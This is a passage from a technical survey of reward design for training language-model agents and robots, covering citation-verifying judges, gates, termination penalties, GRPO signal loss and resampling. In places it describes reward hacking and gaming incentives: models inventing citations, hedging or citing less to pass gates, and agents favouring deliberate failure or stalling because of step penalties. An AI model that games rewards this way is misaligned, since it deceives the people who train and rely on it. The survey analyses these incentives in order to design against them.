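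More expensive judges did not reliably give better verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive, cost about 49 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B. It had the highest F1 on factual support (0.750), but the confidence intervals of all eight judges overlapped. GPT-5-mini, one of the cheaper judges, scored highest on relevance (0.908).

These measurements come from a single document full of planted errors, and only about 115 of its citations supported their claims. Two of the eight judges had also helped produce the labels. Leung and colleagues did not use any of the judges as a reward to train a model. Their results also don't establish how well a judge could do on unclear cases. When the six labelling models disagreed about factual support, each matched the reviewer's final decision only 43% to 67% of the time.

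*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found a similar spread with other verifiers. On the same agent outputs, five verifiers gave rates of unsupported citations that differed three- to sixfold, even though the researchers had tested all five against reference labels. Several were nearly equal at ranking supported citations above unsupported ones. On 208 test items, GPT-4o ranked a random pair correctly with probability 0.87, and a 3-billion-parameter model that runs locally did so with probability 0.88.

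Verifiers that rank citations equally well can still have different thresholds for passing them. A gate's decisions depend on that threshold, so its designer has to measure false acceptances and false rejections separately at the chosen setting, on text like what the policy will produce. Human-labelled test sets for this purpose are becoming available. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) introduces one with 2,458 yes-or-no judgments on research reports and coding tasks.

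### Why the order of the checks matters

Because a model judge takes far more compute than a parser or a lookup, designers run the deterministic checks first and stop when one fails. OpenEnv, the framework behind both DIPGSafetyEnv and *ClarifyRL*, has two components for this, described in *Rubrics*, Hugging Face's guide to writing OpenEnv rewards. "Gate" turns any score below a threshold into 0. "Sequential" runs a list of checks in order and stops with a score of 0 as soon as one returns 0. In the guide's example for code, a program that does not compile scores 0 before any tests run, and one that passes fewer than half its tests scores 0 before the style check.

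The saving depends on how many outputs fail early. If 30% of outputs are malformed and 20% of the remainder cite records that don't exist, the judge reads only 56 of every 100.

Running a parser first also catches malformed output that a lenient judge might overlook, as the grader in *Maco-RL* did. A parser always gives the same result for the same text, while a model judge may not, and Hugging Face advises developers to store the judge's scores where possible and reduce the randomness in its output.

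If a gate stops early, a later check cannot correct an earlier mistake. When a lookup fails a real citation because the database lacks it, the citation never reaches the judge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* uses a later judging stage to correct for real citations that the databases miss. A gate can do the same if the lookup fails only citations that are provably invented and passes unresolved ones to a slower check. Identifiers from a closed list, such as the records supplied with a question, do not need this second stage because the list is complete.

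### How small errors add up over a long answer

Many gates fail an answer if any one of its claims fails, so each additional claim is another chance for a false rejection. If the checker wrongly rejects a sound claim with probability e, and its errors are independent, a flawless answer with n claims fails with probability

1 − (1 − e)^n

If a checker wrongly rejects 3% of sound claims, and its errors are independent, a gate that requires every claim to pass will reject 46% of flawless 20-claim answers (1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46). If the reward were the share of claims that pass, the same checker would give these answers an average reward of 0.97, and each false rejection would lower the reward by 0.05.

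| Sound claims wrongly rejected | Flawless 5-claim answers that fail the gate | Flawless 20-claim answers that fail the gate | Average score of a flawless answer without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 0.99 |
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 0.90 |
| 18.3% | 64% | 98% | 0.82 |

The last row uses the lowest false-rejection rate that Leung and colleagues measured on factual support. At their highest rate, 47%, about three in a million flawless 20-claim answers would pass. The checker could wrongly reject no more than about one sound claim in 390 if fewer than 5% of such answers are to be wrongly rejected.

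A gate that often rejects flawless answers isn't necessarily worse than an average of the claim scores. Suppose the checker catches 90% of invented claims and wrongly rejects 3% of valid ones. An answer with one invented claim among its 20 passes the gate about 6% of the time and a flawless answer passes 54% of the time, which is still a clear difference. Their average scores are 0.93 and 0.97, a gap about as large as the random variation that the checker's errors cause in a single score.

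A less accurate checker changes the comparison. With GPT-5.4-mini's two error rates, the gate passes 1.8% of flawless answers and 0.3% of answers with one unsupported claim, so nearly every answer receives the failing score, whether or not it contains an error. The averaged score is still slightly higher for flawless answers, at 0.82 compared with 0.78.

Errors in practice are unlikely to be independent. If a checker misreads one source, it may reject every claim that cites it, so the false rejections fall on fewer answers than the formula predicts. Dependence is a drawback when a designer requires two judges to agree on a rejection, because both may make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, two judges that each wrongly reject 3% of sound claims would together reject only 0.09%, and 1.8% of flawless 20-claim answers would fail. The share of invented claims caught would fall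 from 90% to 81%.

But model judges share many of their mistakes. In the study by Leung and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each other on 93.6% of decisions. Judging by their F1 scores, each agreed with the reference labels less often than that. A second judge of this kind would therefore remove far fewer false rejections than the calculation suggests.

The formula also rewards the policy for making fewer claims, even when all of them are true. If the judge wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, cutting a fully correct answer from 20 claims to 5 raises its chance of passing from 54% to 86%, while its average score per claim stays at 0.97. Leung and colleagues suggest that judges which reject too many good citations could train models to hedge more or cite less. They did not test this in training, but a gate on every claim creates an incentive to make fewer claims even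 with a judge much more accurate than any of the eight they measured.

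## What changes when a failure ends the episode?

In a task with many steps, a gate can end the episode at the step where the agent fails, so the agent loses any reward it would have received afterwards. The size of the loss depends on when the agent fails and how the task assigns rewards. In some tasks, failing increases the agent's total reward because continuing would have brought larger penalties.

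### The reward an agent gives up

Let V_t be the value of carrying on at step t, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from that step onwards if it does not fail there. If it does fail, a termination gate pays a terminal score r_end and nothing more. The failure therefore costs

V_t − r_end

With a terminal score of −0.2 and a V_t of 0.9, the failure costs 1.1, and most of that is forfeited reward.

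Many trainers also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. The table shows how timing and discounting change the forfeited reward V_t in two tasks of 20 steps. The first task gives a reward of 0.05 at every step. The second gives a reward of 1 at the end if the agent succeeds, and the agent's chance of success is 30% at step 3 and 90% at step 19.

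| Task | Forfeited at step 3 | Forfeited at step 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per step, no discounting | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 per step, γ = 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 1 for final success, no discounting | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 1 for final success, γ = 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

When a failure ends the episode, the agent loses more expected reward by failing early if rewards arrive at each step, but more by failing late if the reward arrives only at the end, because it was closer to success. With a reward only at the end, an agent that can no longer succeed loses nothing by failing, so a terminal score of 0 does not deter it.

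When a failure only ends the episode, the agent keeps the reward it has already earned. An agent that fails at step 19 of the first task keeps 0.90 from the previous 18 steps, while a score gate would erase it. In *Maco-RL*, the first malformed tool call both ends the episode and sets its whole reward to zero.

### When failing pays better than continuing

Designers often charge a small cost for each step so that an agent does not wander. Suppose the cost is 0.1, the agent has 30 steps left, and it has a 20% chance of a final reward of 1. Continuing is worth

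−0.1 × 30 + 0.2 × 1 = −2.8

A failure that ends the episode with a score of −1 is 1.8 points better than continuing, so training will favour failing. This would be true even if success were certain, because 30 steps of cost and a final reward of 1 add up to −2. The incentive to fail shrinks as fewer steps remain. With 12 steps left and the same 20% chance of success, continuing and failing are both worth −1, and with fewer steps left continuing is better.

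To prevent this, the terminal score has to lie below the value of continuing at every point the agent can reach. For a step cost c, n remaining steps and a probability p of a final reward R, the condition is

r_end < −c·n + p·R

A designer rarely knows p, but setting it to zero gives a safe bound, r_end < −c·n, where n is the longest possible remainder of the episode. In the example, the terminal score would have to be below −3.

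Discounting loosens the requirement, because later step penalties count for less. They add up to at most c/(1 − γ), however long the episode. In the example, continuing is worth about −1.53 when γ is 0.95, so the agent still does better by failing for −1. Lowering γ to 0.9 raises the value of continuing to about −0.95, which is slightly better than failing.

*Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) uses this kind of bound to set penalties for agents that have to reach a goal while avoiding certain regions. Each penalty is an earlier one multiplied by a factor that, in a deterministic environment, equals the number of steps the agent may take on a detour. With a step penalty of 0.1 and a factor of 30, the penalty is 3 for passing through an undesirable region, 90 for passing through one of the worst regions or finishing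 at the wrong goal, and 2,700 for the worst kind of ending.

Raising the other rewards has the same effect as lowering the terminal score. If the designer adds 0.1 to every step, the step cost disappears and continuing is worth 0.2. Adding 0.2 creates the opposite problem. The agent now earns 0.1 for each step it stays in the episode, so if a correct answer ends the episode, an agent that could answer at once gains another 2.9 by waiting until the last of its 30 steps. A constant added to every step changes which policy is best because episodes differ in length. (Potential-based shaping avoids this by adding intermediate rewards that cancel out over the episode.)

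Verma recommends giving a speed bonus only when the task succeeds or a checker confirms real progress, so that an agent doesn't earn it for stopping early. If this bonus replaces the step penalty and is never negative, continuing can't be worth less than zero.

### Terminations and time limits

Episodes also end because a trainer runs out of time or computation, and these endings need a different calculation. Many methods train a critic, a second network that estimates the value of each situation. Its target for a step is the reward at that step plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. After a true termination there is no next situation, so the target is just the last reward. After a time-limit cut-off, the target should still include the estimate, because the task could have continued.

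A robot that earns 1 per step, with γ at 0.99, has a discounted return of 100 if it walks indefinitely. If the trainer cuts the run at step 1,000 and records this as a termination, the target for the last step is 1 instead of 100. The critic then learns that an ordinary walking step has little value, and the error spreads backwards to earlier steps. If the trainer instead records a fall as a cut-off, the gate has no effect, because the target for the fall still includes the reward for continuing to walk.

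Research on walking robots often involves both kinds of ending. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) treats a fall as final in its analysis and cuts simulated runs off at 1,000 steps. *LOCU* (2026), a method for training under several constraints, does not end episodes early. After a fall, it holds the robot's state and reward fixed for the rest of the episode, so that differences in episode length do not distort the measured constraint violations.

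Reaching a limit that belongs to the task is a real ending. If a search agent may make only ten searches, running out of them is a failure to answer in time, and the agent needs to know how many it has left. GRPO has no critic, so the choice of whether to treat a limit as a real ending is made in the reward. A trainer that gives 0 to every unfinished rollout scores an agent that was one step from the answer the same as one that invented a tool name at the start. That is reasonable if the limit will also apply in use. If the limit exists only to save computation, leaving those rollouts out of the update is more accurate.

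### Early-terminated decision processes

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gave a formal basis to the practice of ending episodes on failure, which robot simulators already did after a fall. The paper starts from a constrained decision process, in which an agent maximises its reward while keeping the total of a separate cost within a limit C. The early-terminated version replaces the constraint with a final state. The agent moves and earns reward as usual until its accumulated cost b exceeds C, when it enters the final state and receives a terminal score.

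They prove that both problems have the same best policy if the terminal score is low enough. A policy that respects the limit earns the same total in either version. A policy that breaks it earns its rewards up to that point plus the terminal score, which can be set low enough that the total is less than the best compliant policy earns. The proof covers deterministic environments and policies, where a policy either always breaks the limit or never does. When failures happen by chance, the earlier comparison of bold and cautious policies applies, and rarer failures need larger penalties.

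Early termination can also shorten the search for a good policy, since the agent never has to explore what lies beyond a violation. For small deterministic problems with |S| states, |S_c| of them forbidden, the worst-case loss during learning falls by a factor of at least

|S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1)

With 1,000 states, 600 of them forbidden, the factor is about 2.5. The result assumes that an agent can never leave the forbidden region once it enters.

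The experiments include a maze with lava. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 30, each other step gives a penalty of 0.1, and an episode lasts at most 32 steps. Sun and colleagues set the terminal score to −10, which satisfies the condition derived above because the step penalties total at most 3.2. With a score of −1, an agent that had no chance of reaching the goal would have scored higher by stepping into the lava whenever it had more than ten steps left. They also found that lower terminal scores made agents more cautious in other navigation tasks, with fewer violations and less reward.

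Ending episodes early has a drawback that Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. An agent that stops at its first violation sees only a small part of the environment and may not know what to do elsewhere. To help the agent generalise, they added a recurrent network that summarises the last few steps. Their method reached the goal in 10 of 10 trials on an easy maze and 8 of 10 on a hard one. TD3, the standard algorithm they extended, succeeded in 2 of 10 on each, and two methods for constrained problems succeeded in at most 4. The gap does not measure the effect of termination alone, because their method also includes the recurrent network.

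In a more direct test on three simulated walking robots, both TD3 and the recurrent version learned to walk when a fall ended the episode, but not when the episode continued. A robot lying on the ground produces many steps of data that have little to do with walking.

Sun and colleagues ended the episode at the first violation, even in navigation tasks that allow more, such as 25 entries into dangerous areas. On a car-driving task, this gave higher reward and fewer violations than letting the agent track how many violations and how much time it had left. They note that this approach must fail when the agent starts inside a ring of forbidden ground, its goal lies outside, and the task allows one crossing. Because the crossing ends the episode, the agent never learns how to behave outside the ring.

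### Ending with a probability

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", object to certain termination on two grounds. It makes exploration too cautious, and it gives the agent no information about how to recover, because every violation ends the same way. Their alternative ends the stream of rewards with a probability that grows with the size of the violation:

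δ = max over i of p_i · min(1, c_i / c_i^max)

Here c_i is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, c_i^max is a running average of the largest recent excess, and p_i is the highest termination probability for that limit. The trainer multiplies the reward at that step and all later ones by 1 − δ while the simulated robot keeps running, so it does not have to decide at random whether to end the episode.

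Suppose a joint has a torque limit of 3 newton-metres and reaches 3.6, the running average of the largest excess is 1.2, and p is 0.25. Then δ is 0.125, and the robot keeps 87.5% of its reward from that step on. After five such steps in a row, it keeps 51%. Halving the excess also halves δ, so the robot keeps more reward for a partial correction, even while the joint is still over the limit.

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 limits. They set p to 1 for knee or body collisions and hard foot impacts. For most other limits, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which leaves room for mistakes early on. On flat ground in simulation, this method earned an average reward of 682.9 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 593.2 and 8% for another constrained method. Ending the reward at any violation earned 0, which they attribute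 to the robot always violating some limit at the start of training.

That comparison does not fully test the early-terminated process, because the version with certain termination was their own adaptation and did not reproduce Sun and colleagues' recurrent method. Another variant kept the graded formula but set every p to 1, and it also earned 0. With so many limits, grading the probability was apparently not enough, and the robot also had to keep most of its reward after an ordinary violation.

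The trained policies also worked on a physical robot. The robot succeeded in 79.4% of attempts over stairs, a slope and a platform, and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time. A variant that turned the walking task into a constraint succeeded in 90.6% of attempts but exceeded a torque limit 1.7% of the time.

Scaling down later rewards discourages violations only if those rewards are positive, and Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that they are. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, found that penalty terms are a problem because a violation also shrinks any penalty given at the same moment. A penalty of 0.4 for excessive power use falls to 0.2 when δ is 0.5 and vanishes when δ is 1. They therefore rewrite every such penalty as a bounded, non-negative reward, for example by rewarding low power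 use. On simulated lunar terrain, their four-legged robot with an arm spent up to ten times less time violating soft limits than an unconstrained version, and it violated no hard ones.

*SoloParkour* (2024) had already applied the same termination formula to robots that move by sight. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) later examined what objective these methods optimise. It shows that adding a constant κ to every reward adds κ times the probability that the agent survives to a random stopping time. By the same algebra, a penalty of 0.1 per step subtracts 0.1 times that probability, which is why it gives the agent a reason to end the episode early. On a simulated human body with 90 muscles, one of the paper's algorithms reached its most natural gait after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for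 the reference method.

However, the guarantee is weak because it concerns an average over time. Individual violations remain possible, and Milosevic and colleagues construct a case where total violations grow without limit while the survival probability stays the same. Once an agent has lost nearly all its future reward, further violations reduce it very little. The fixed deduction that *Maco-RL* first tried had a similar weakness, since ten format errors removed the whole reward of an agent that would otherwise score 1, and further errors had no effect.

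### Language-model agents after a bad tool call

For a language-model agent, ending the rollout at the first invented identifier saves computation. If each step has a 5% chance of such an error, a 20-step rollout lasts 12.8 steps on average. At a 20% error rate, which is plausible for an untrained agent, it lasts 4.9 steps, and only 4% of rollouts reach step 15. The agent then gets little practice at the later parts of the task, as in the limited state visitation that Sun and colleagues describe. A false rejection by the checker also does more damage, because it ends the rollout before anyone can see whether the agent would have succeeded.

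Ending the episode also applies the penalty to fewer steps. In the earlier example of an invalid call at step 3 of 20, only the first three steps enter the update. GRPO doesn't distinguish the invalid call from the two valid calls before it, so those also become less probable. The original version of GRPO averages the loss over each rollout's tokens, so if all steps are the same length, each token in the three-step rollout carries nearly seven times as much weight as it would in the full rollout.

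When a failure ends the episode, the agent can't practice recovering from it. In ordinary use, a tool server that receives an invalid name can return an error message, and the agent can read it, look up the valid names and try again. If training always stops at the error, no episode includes that message followed by a success.

A score gate lets the agent repair an invalid call but still gives the episode zero, so the agent isn't rewarded for the repair. The table compares a score gate with a reward of 1 for success minus 0.2 for an invalid call, using a group of four rollouts: one succeeds without errors, one makes an invalid call but repairs it and succeeds, and two make an invalid call and fail.

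| Rollout | Score gate | Advantage | Deduction of 0.2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error, succeeds | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.17 |
| Error, repaired, succeeds | 0 | −0.58 | 0.8 | +0.81 |
| Error, fails | 0 | −0.58 | −0.2 | −0.99 |
| Error, fails | 0 | −0.58 | −0.2 | −0.99 |

Under the score gate, the update makes the repair less probable, as it does the failures. A termination gate would at least leave the repair out of the update. The deduction makes the repair more probable while still ranking it below a clean success. But because GRPO credits the rollout as a whole, the deduction also gives the invalid call in that rollout a positive advantage.

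Whether repair is worth teaching depends on whether the error can be undone. An invalid tool name usually changes nothing outside the conversation. A payment to an invented account number, or a final answer that has already reached the user, may be impossible to take back. Sun and colleagues' argument that termination saves experience depends on failures being irreversible, since an agent in their setting cannot leave a forbidden state.

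For agents that fill in web forms, Verma recommends penalties for invalid, unsafe or repeated actions, whether or not the task succeeds. The book also discusses a "hard terminal gate", which rewards intermediate steps only if the task succeeds but does not end the episode. Verma warns that under this rule, an agent that still fails every task earns no reward for any of its steps. These recommendations are design advice, and Verma does not discuss whether an invalid call should end the episode.

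A trainer could adapt the robotics methods by multiplying the final reward by 0.8 for each invalid call, which corresponds to a termination probability of 0.2. An episode that recovered and succeeded would then earn 0.8 after one invalid call and 0.33 after five. The multiplier could start near 1 and fall during training, just as the four-legged robot's soft limits tighten. The robotics results may not carry over, however, because robots receive rewards at every step and most language-model agents receive only one, at the end.

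Daneshmand and colleagues instead hand control to a separate recovery policy when a robot leaves a safe region, so that it can continue its task. The trainer leaves the recovery actions out of the main policy-gradient update because the policy in training did not choose them. In simulation, this method led to between 21 and 255 times fewer falls than PPO, a standard training algorithm, with equal or better final reward. This result depends on having a working recovery controller. For a language-model agent, a script could replace an invented tool name with a valid one and let the rollout continue. The agent would then practise the later steps but not the repair. *SafeExplorer* addresses this with an extra training term that teaches the main policy to imitate the recovery policy, using only recoveries that succeeded.

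## How much learning signal does a gate remove?

A hard gate gives every failing output the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all the rollouts fail. If each rollout passes with probability p, independently of the others, this happens to a group of G rollouts with probability

(1 − p)^G

A gate can also weaken the learning signal in groups where some rollouts pass. If the penalty for failing is severe, it accounts for most of the variation in reward, so GRPO gives good and mediocre passing answers almost the same advantage.

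### Groups in which every rollout fails

The table applies the formula to groups of eight and splits the remaining groups by how many rollouts pass.

| Pass rate | None pass | One passes | Two or more pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 7% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 66% | 28% | 6% |
| 30% | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 90% | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The quality terms behind the gate can rank passing rollouts only when a group has at least two. If only one rollout passes, it gets an advantage of 2.65 regardless of its quality. At a pass rate of 5%, about five in six of the groups that produce an update have only one passing rollout, so they train the policy only to pass the gate.

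When every episode in a group gets the same failing reward, a harsher penalty does not restore the learning signal. *BV-Blend* (2026) proves that the advantages are zero whatever that reward is. A baseline from outside the group, such as the average reward on that prompt earlier in training, would make the advantages negative if the policy used to pass. If the policy has always failed on that prompt, the average equals the failing reward and the advantages are still zero.

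Groups in which every rollout passes can still be useful. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, study a correctness gate that gives 0 for a wrong answer and a graded score for the reasoning behind a right one. The variance of the rewards in a group is then

σ² = p_c·ν + p_c·(1 − p_c)·μ²

where p_c is the share of rollouts that are correct, and μ and ν are the mean and variance of the correct rollouts' scores. If all the rollouts are correct, σ² equals ν, so the group teaches something as long as the scores differ. If none are correct, σ² is zero. The paper calls the fraction of prompts with a variance above zero the effective gradient ratio.

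With a plain right-or-wrong reward, a policy that is right 90% of the time gets the same reward for all eight responses in 43% of groups. Graded reward terms that apply only once a response passes the gate can restore a learning signal in those groups, but they don't help a policy that rarely passes.

When every response in a group fails the gate, the policy gets no update. This is partly intended, because a weighted sum would reinforce the best-written fabrications in the group. But it also means the policy gets no training signal towards citing real records.

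Many trainers add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from a frozen reference model. This term remains when the advantages are zero, so the policy can still change. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) warn in *VeriGate* that the KL term, acting alone, can make the policy unlearn things on hard prompts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated the effect by training only on 190 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved either in all of 512 attempts or in none. The KL term dominated the updates.

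### How many groups training runs lose

Because prompts differ in difficulty, a policy's average pass rate is a poor guide to how many groups it will lose. A policy that always passes on 30% of prompts and never passes on the rest has an average pass rate of 30%, but every group is either all passes or all failures.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that 58.77% of the 16,882 training steps in a standard GRPO run produced zero-variance groups, which used more than 46 million tokens. The run trained on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, with eight rollouts per group. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training. *EP-GRPO* takes the rise as a sign that the problem does not go away as models improve, but the figure combines groups whose answers are all right with groups whose answers are all wrong, so part of the rise could come from the model mastering more problems. *DAPO*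 (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the number of prompts with perfect accuracy kept increasing during training.

Agrawal and colleagues counted only the prompts that received no reward, before and after one pass through the training data.

| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | Dataset | Before training | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
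| 7 billion parameters | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

The choice of dataset mattered far more than model size, and one pass of training recovered few of the lost prompts.

Lost groups do not fully explain why hard prompts improve slowly. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which also used groups of eight, the hardest prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. But 35 of the 156 prompts analysed contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation did not slow them down either, since it made their updates about 17% larger than those of easy prompts.

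All these rates come from rewards based on whether a mathematics answer is correct. A gate on format or invented identifiers could remove far fewer groups or far more, depending on how often the untrained model passes it.

### How a large penalty hides differences in quality

Suppose three of four rollouts pass a gate with quality scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the fourth fails. The table shows how the four advantages change with the reward for failure, r_fail. The last column gives the share of reward variance that comes from quality differences among the passing rollouts. It uses the *SCOPE-RL* formula with μ, the average passing score, replaced by μ − r_fail.

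| Reward for failure | Failed rollout | Quality 0.2 | Quality 0.5 | Quality 0.9 | Variance from quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.18 | −0.59 | +0.29 | +1.47 | 54% |
| −1 | −1.62 | +0.07 | +0.49 | +1.06 | 12% |
| −10 | −1.73 | +0.50 | +0.57 | +0.66 | 0.3% |

With a failure score of −10, the update reinforces the weakest passing answer about three quarters as strongly as the best one. The failed rollout's advantage hardly changes when the failure score drops from −1 to −10, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that grows with the penalty. Beyond a certain point, a harsher penalty removes information about quality and adds almost no pressure against failing.

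The drawback of a penalty of 0 is that the weakest passing answer gets a negative advantage, so the update discourages it even though it passed. This may be undesirable early in training, when the policy is still learning to pass at all.

If the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the gap in advantage between the best and worst passing answers stays at 0.7 for any penalty. But with a failure score of −10, the failed rollout has an advantage of −7.9 and dominates the update.

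The compression affects only groups that contain a failure. With groups of eight, that is 57% of groups if 10% of rollouts fail, and 8% if 1% fail. A large penalty therefore hides differences in quality mainly while the policy is still learning to pass. If the policy never learns to pass reliably, as in the chess experiment where the better model still failed in 39 of 100 positions, the compression continues throughout training.

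### Dropping groups and sampling again

The simplest fix, which *DAPO* calls dynamic sampling, is to replace zero-variance groups. The trainer samples 16 answers to each prompt, drops prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, and draws new ones until the batch is full. Each update then uses the same number of informative prompts, which makes the size and noise of updates more stable.

The paper added five techniques to GRPO one after another, starting from a score of 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems. The last technique, dynamic sampling, raised the score from 42% to 50%. This 8-point gain measures its effect on a system that already had the other four.

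Other researchers have not always found a benefit. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the full DAPO method, its average over six benchmarks was 24.6%, against 24.8% for plain GRPO. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling held accuracy back after about step 75. The paper suggests that it may remove the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones. This explanation does not fit the rule in *DAPO*, which keeps or removes all the responses to a prompt together, so the cause is unclear.

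Resampling also takes more computation. At the rate measured in *EP-GRPO*, a trainer would need to sample about 2.4 groups for every one it keeps. If every prompt had a 1% pass rate, it would need about 13 groups, or just over 100 rollouts, for each one kept. *DAPO* argues that the added time can be small because in many systems the whole batch already waits for the few longest answers.

Several methods are designed to avoid generating groups with identical rewards. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) trains an estimator to predict the success rate on each prompt and keeps the prompts with intermediate predicted rates. *Selective Rollout* (2026) stops a group early if its partly finished rollouts seem likely to end with identical rewards.

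A more basic limitation of filtering with hard gates is that if a model invents a citation every time it answers a certain kind of question, the filter removes those questions. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this criticism of *DAPO* and instead gives harder prompts more samples. At a pass rate of 1%, the chance of at least one pass rises from 8% with eight rollouts to 47% with 64 and 92% with 256. Extra samples don't help if the model never passes.

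A trainer that uses a gate with graded terms should also filter by reward variance rather than pass rate. *DAPO* can discard prompts with perfect accuracy because its reward has only two values. With a graded gate, the same rule would discard groups in which every response passes, and those groups provide the most signal about quality.

### Scoring the steps when every rollout fails

When every answer in a group is wrong, Agrawal and colleagues keep the group and take the training signal from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO for groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

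Each step receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in that solution. The trainer subtracts the average of these sums over the whole group, divides by their standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in the step. A step that leads to sound reasoning becomes more likely even if the solution ends in a wrong answer.

The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the reported scores. It includes variants that combine the step scores into one score for the whole solution, and variants that use step scores on every prompt.

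| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| One combined step score, on every prompt | 10.0% |
| One combined step score, only when all rollouts fail | 26.7% |
| Separate step scores, on every prompt | 21.7% |
| Separate step scores, only when all rollouts fail | 27.8% |

Restricting the step scores to failed groups affected the result more than how the trainer assigned them. Applying the process reward model to every prompt gave worse results than using no step scores.

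The abstract reports improvements of about 20% for the 1.5-billion model and 12% for the 7-billion model. These are averages of relative gains, but accuracy rose by only 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. On AIME, the larger model's relative gain of 50% comes from solving three problems instead of two. Agrawal and colleagues also trained only on prompts that still got no reward after one pass of GRPO. Accuracy there stayed close to zero with every method, even when step scores gave the policy something to learn from.

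*TRCA* (2026) applies a related idea to agents that act over many steps. When every rollout in a group has the same final outcome, it sets the advantage from that outcome to zero, so its scores for individual steps become the main way to distinguish the rollouts.

The choice of step score matters more for a gate on invented facts than it does in mathematics. A score that measures fluency or completeness will favour polished fabrications over clumsy ones, as a weighted sum does. Rewarding the model for searching the right documents, or for checking an identifier before citing it, would favour behaviour that leads to passing the gate.

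### A substitute reward with an average of zero

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains models on mathematics problems without reference answers. The model answers each problem eight times, and a program tries to prove the most common answer correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. If the proof succeeds, every rollout with that answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If it fails, giving all eight rollouts 0 would leave no learning signal from that problem.

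Their substitute, called ResZero, ranks the less common answers by how many rollouts agree with them. Let α be the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer. For a rollout with any other answer, let z be the share of the remaining minority rollouts that agree with it, and let z̄ be the average of z over the minority. The rewards are

minority answer: α·(z − z̄) + c·α²

most common answer: −c·α + c·α²

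with c set to 0.01. They always add up to zero over the group.

Suppose four rollouts answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 20. Each 12 gets a reward of −0.0025, each 15 gets about +0.086 and the 20 gets about −0.248. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42. In this group, ResZero barely penalises the majority and moves probability from the rarest answer to the second most common, although Chen and colleagues describe it as penalising the unproven majority. If the four minority answers were all different, each majority rollout would get an advantage of about −1 and each of the others about +1. If all eight rollouts agreed, every reward would be zero and the group would still provide no learning signal.

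Chen and colleagues compared four ways of handling a failed proof. The figures are averages over nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general tasks.

| Reward when the proof fails | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResZero | 35.40% | 31.85% | 43.90% |
| Zero for every rollout | 33.48% | 30.63% | 43.23% |
| Reward for a randomly chosen answer | 30.14% | 27.80% | 37.03% |
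| Reward for the most common answer | 28.26% | 30.55% | 34.16% |

ResZero beat the zero reward by an average of 1.3 points, with the smallest gain on the largest model. The random and majority rewards both did worse than the zero reward on all three models, by up to 9 points. An uninformative group therefore does less harm than a misleading one, and a repair is worth adding only if it provides real information.

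ResZero also suits failures that leave doubt about whether the answer was wrong. The proof system had a recall of 88.0%, so a failed proof often means that the system could not confirm a correct answer. Agreement among the other rollouts may then provide some evidence about the truth. There is no such doubt when a lookup in a complete list shows that a record does not exist, and a vote among several invented record numbers would not identify a real one.

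### Adding a correct answer to the group

If the trainer knows the right answer, it can put that answer into the failed group. *EmoGavel* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that watches a video clip and chooses which of two descriptions better fits a person's emotional state. In some pairs, one description contains a planted error, which the model also has to find and correct. A wrong choice scores 0, and a right choice scores 1 plus a bonus for finding and correcting the error.

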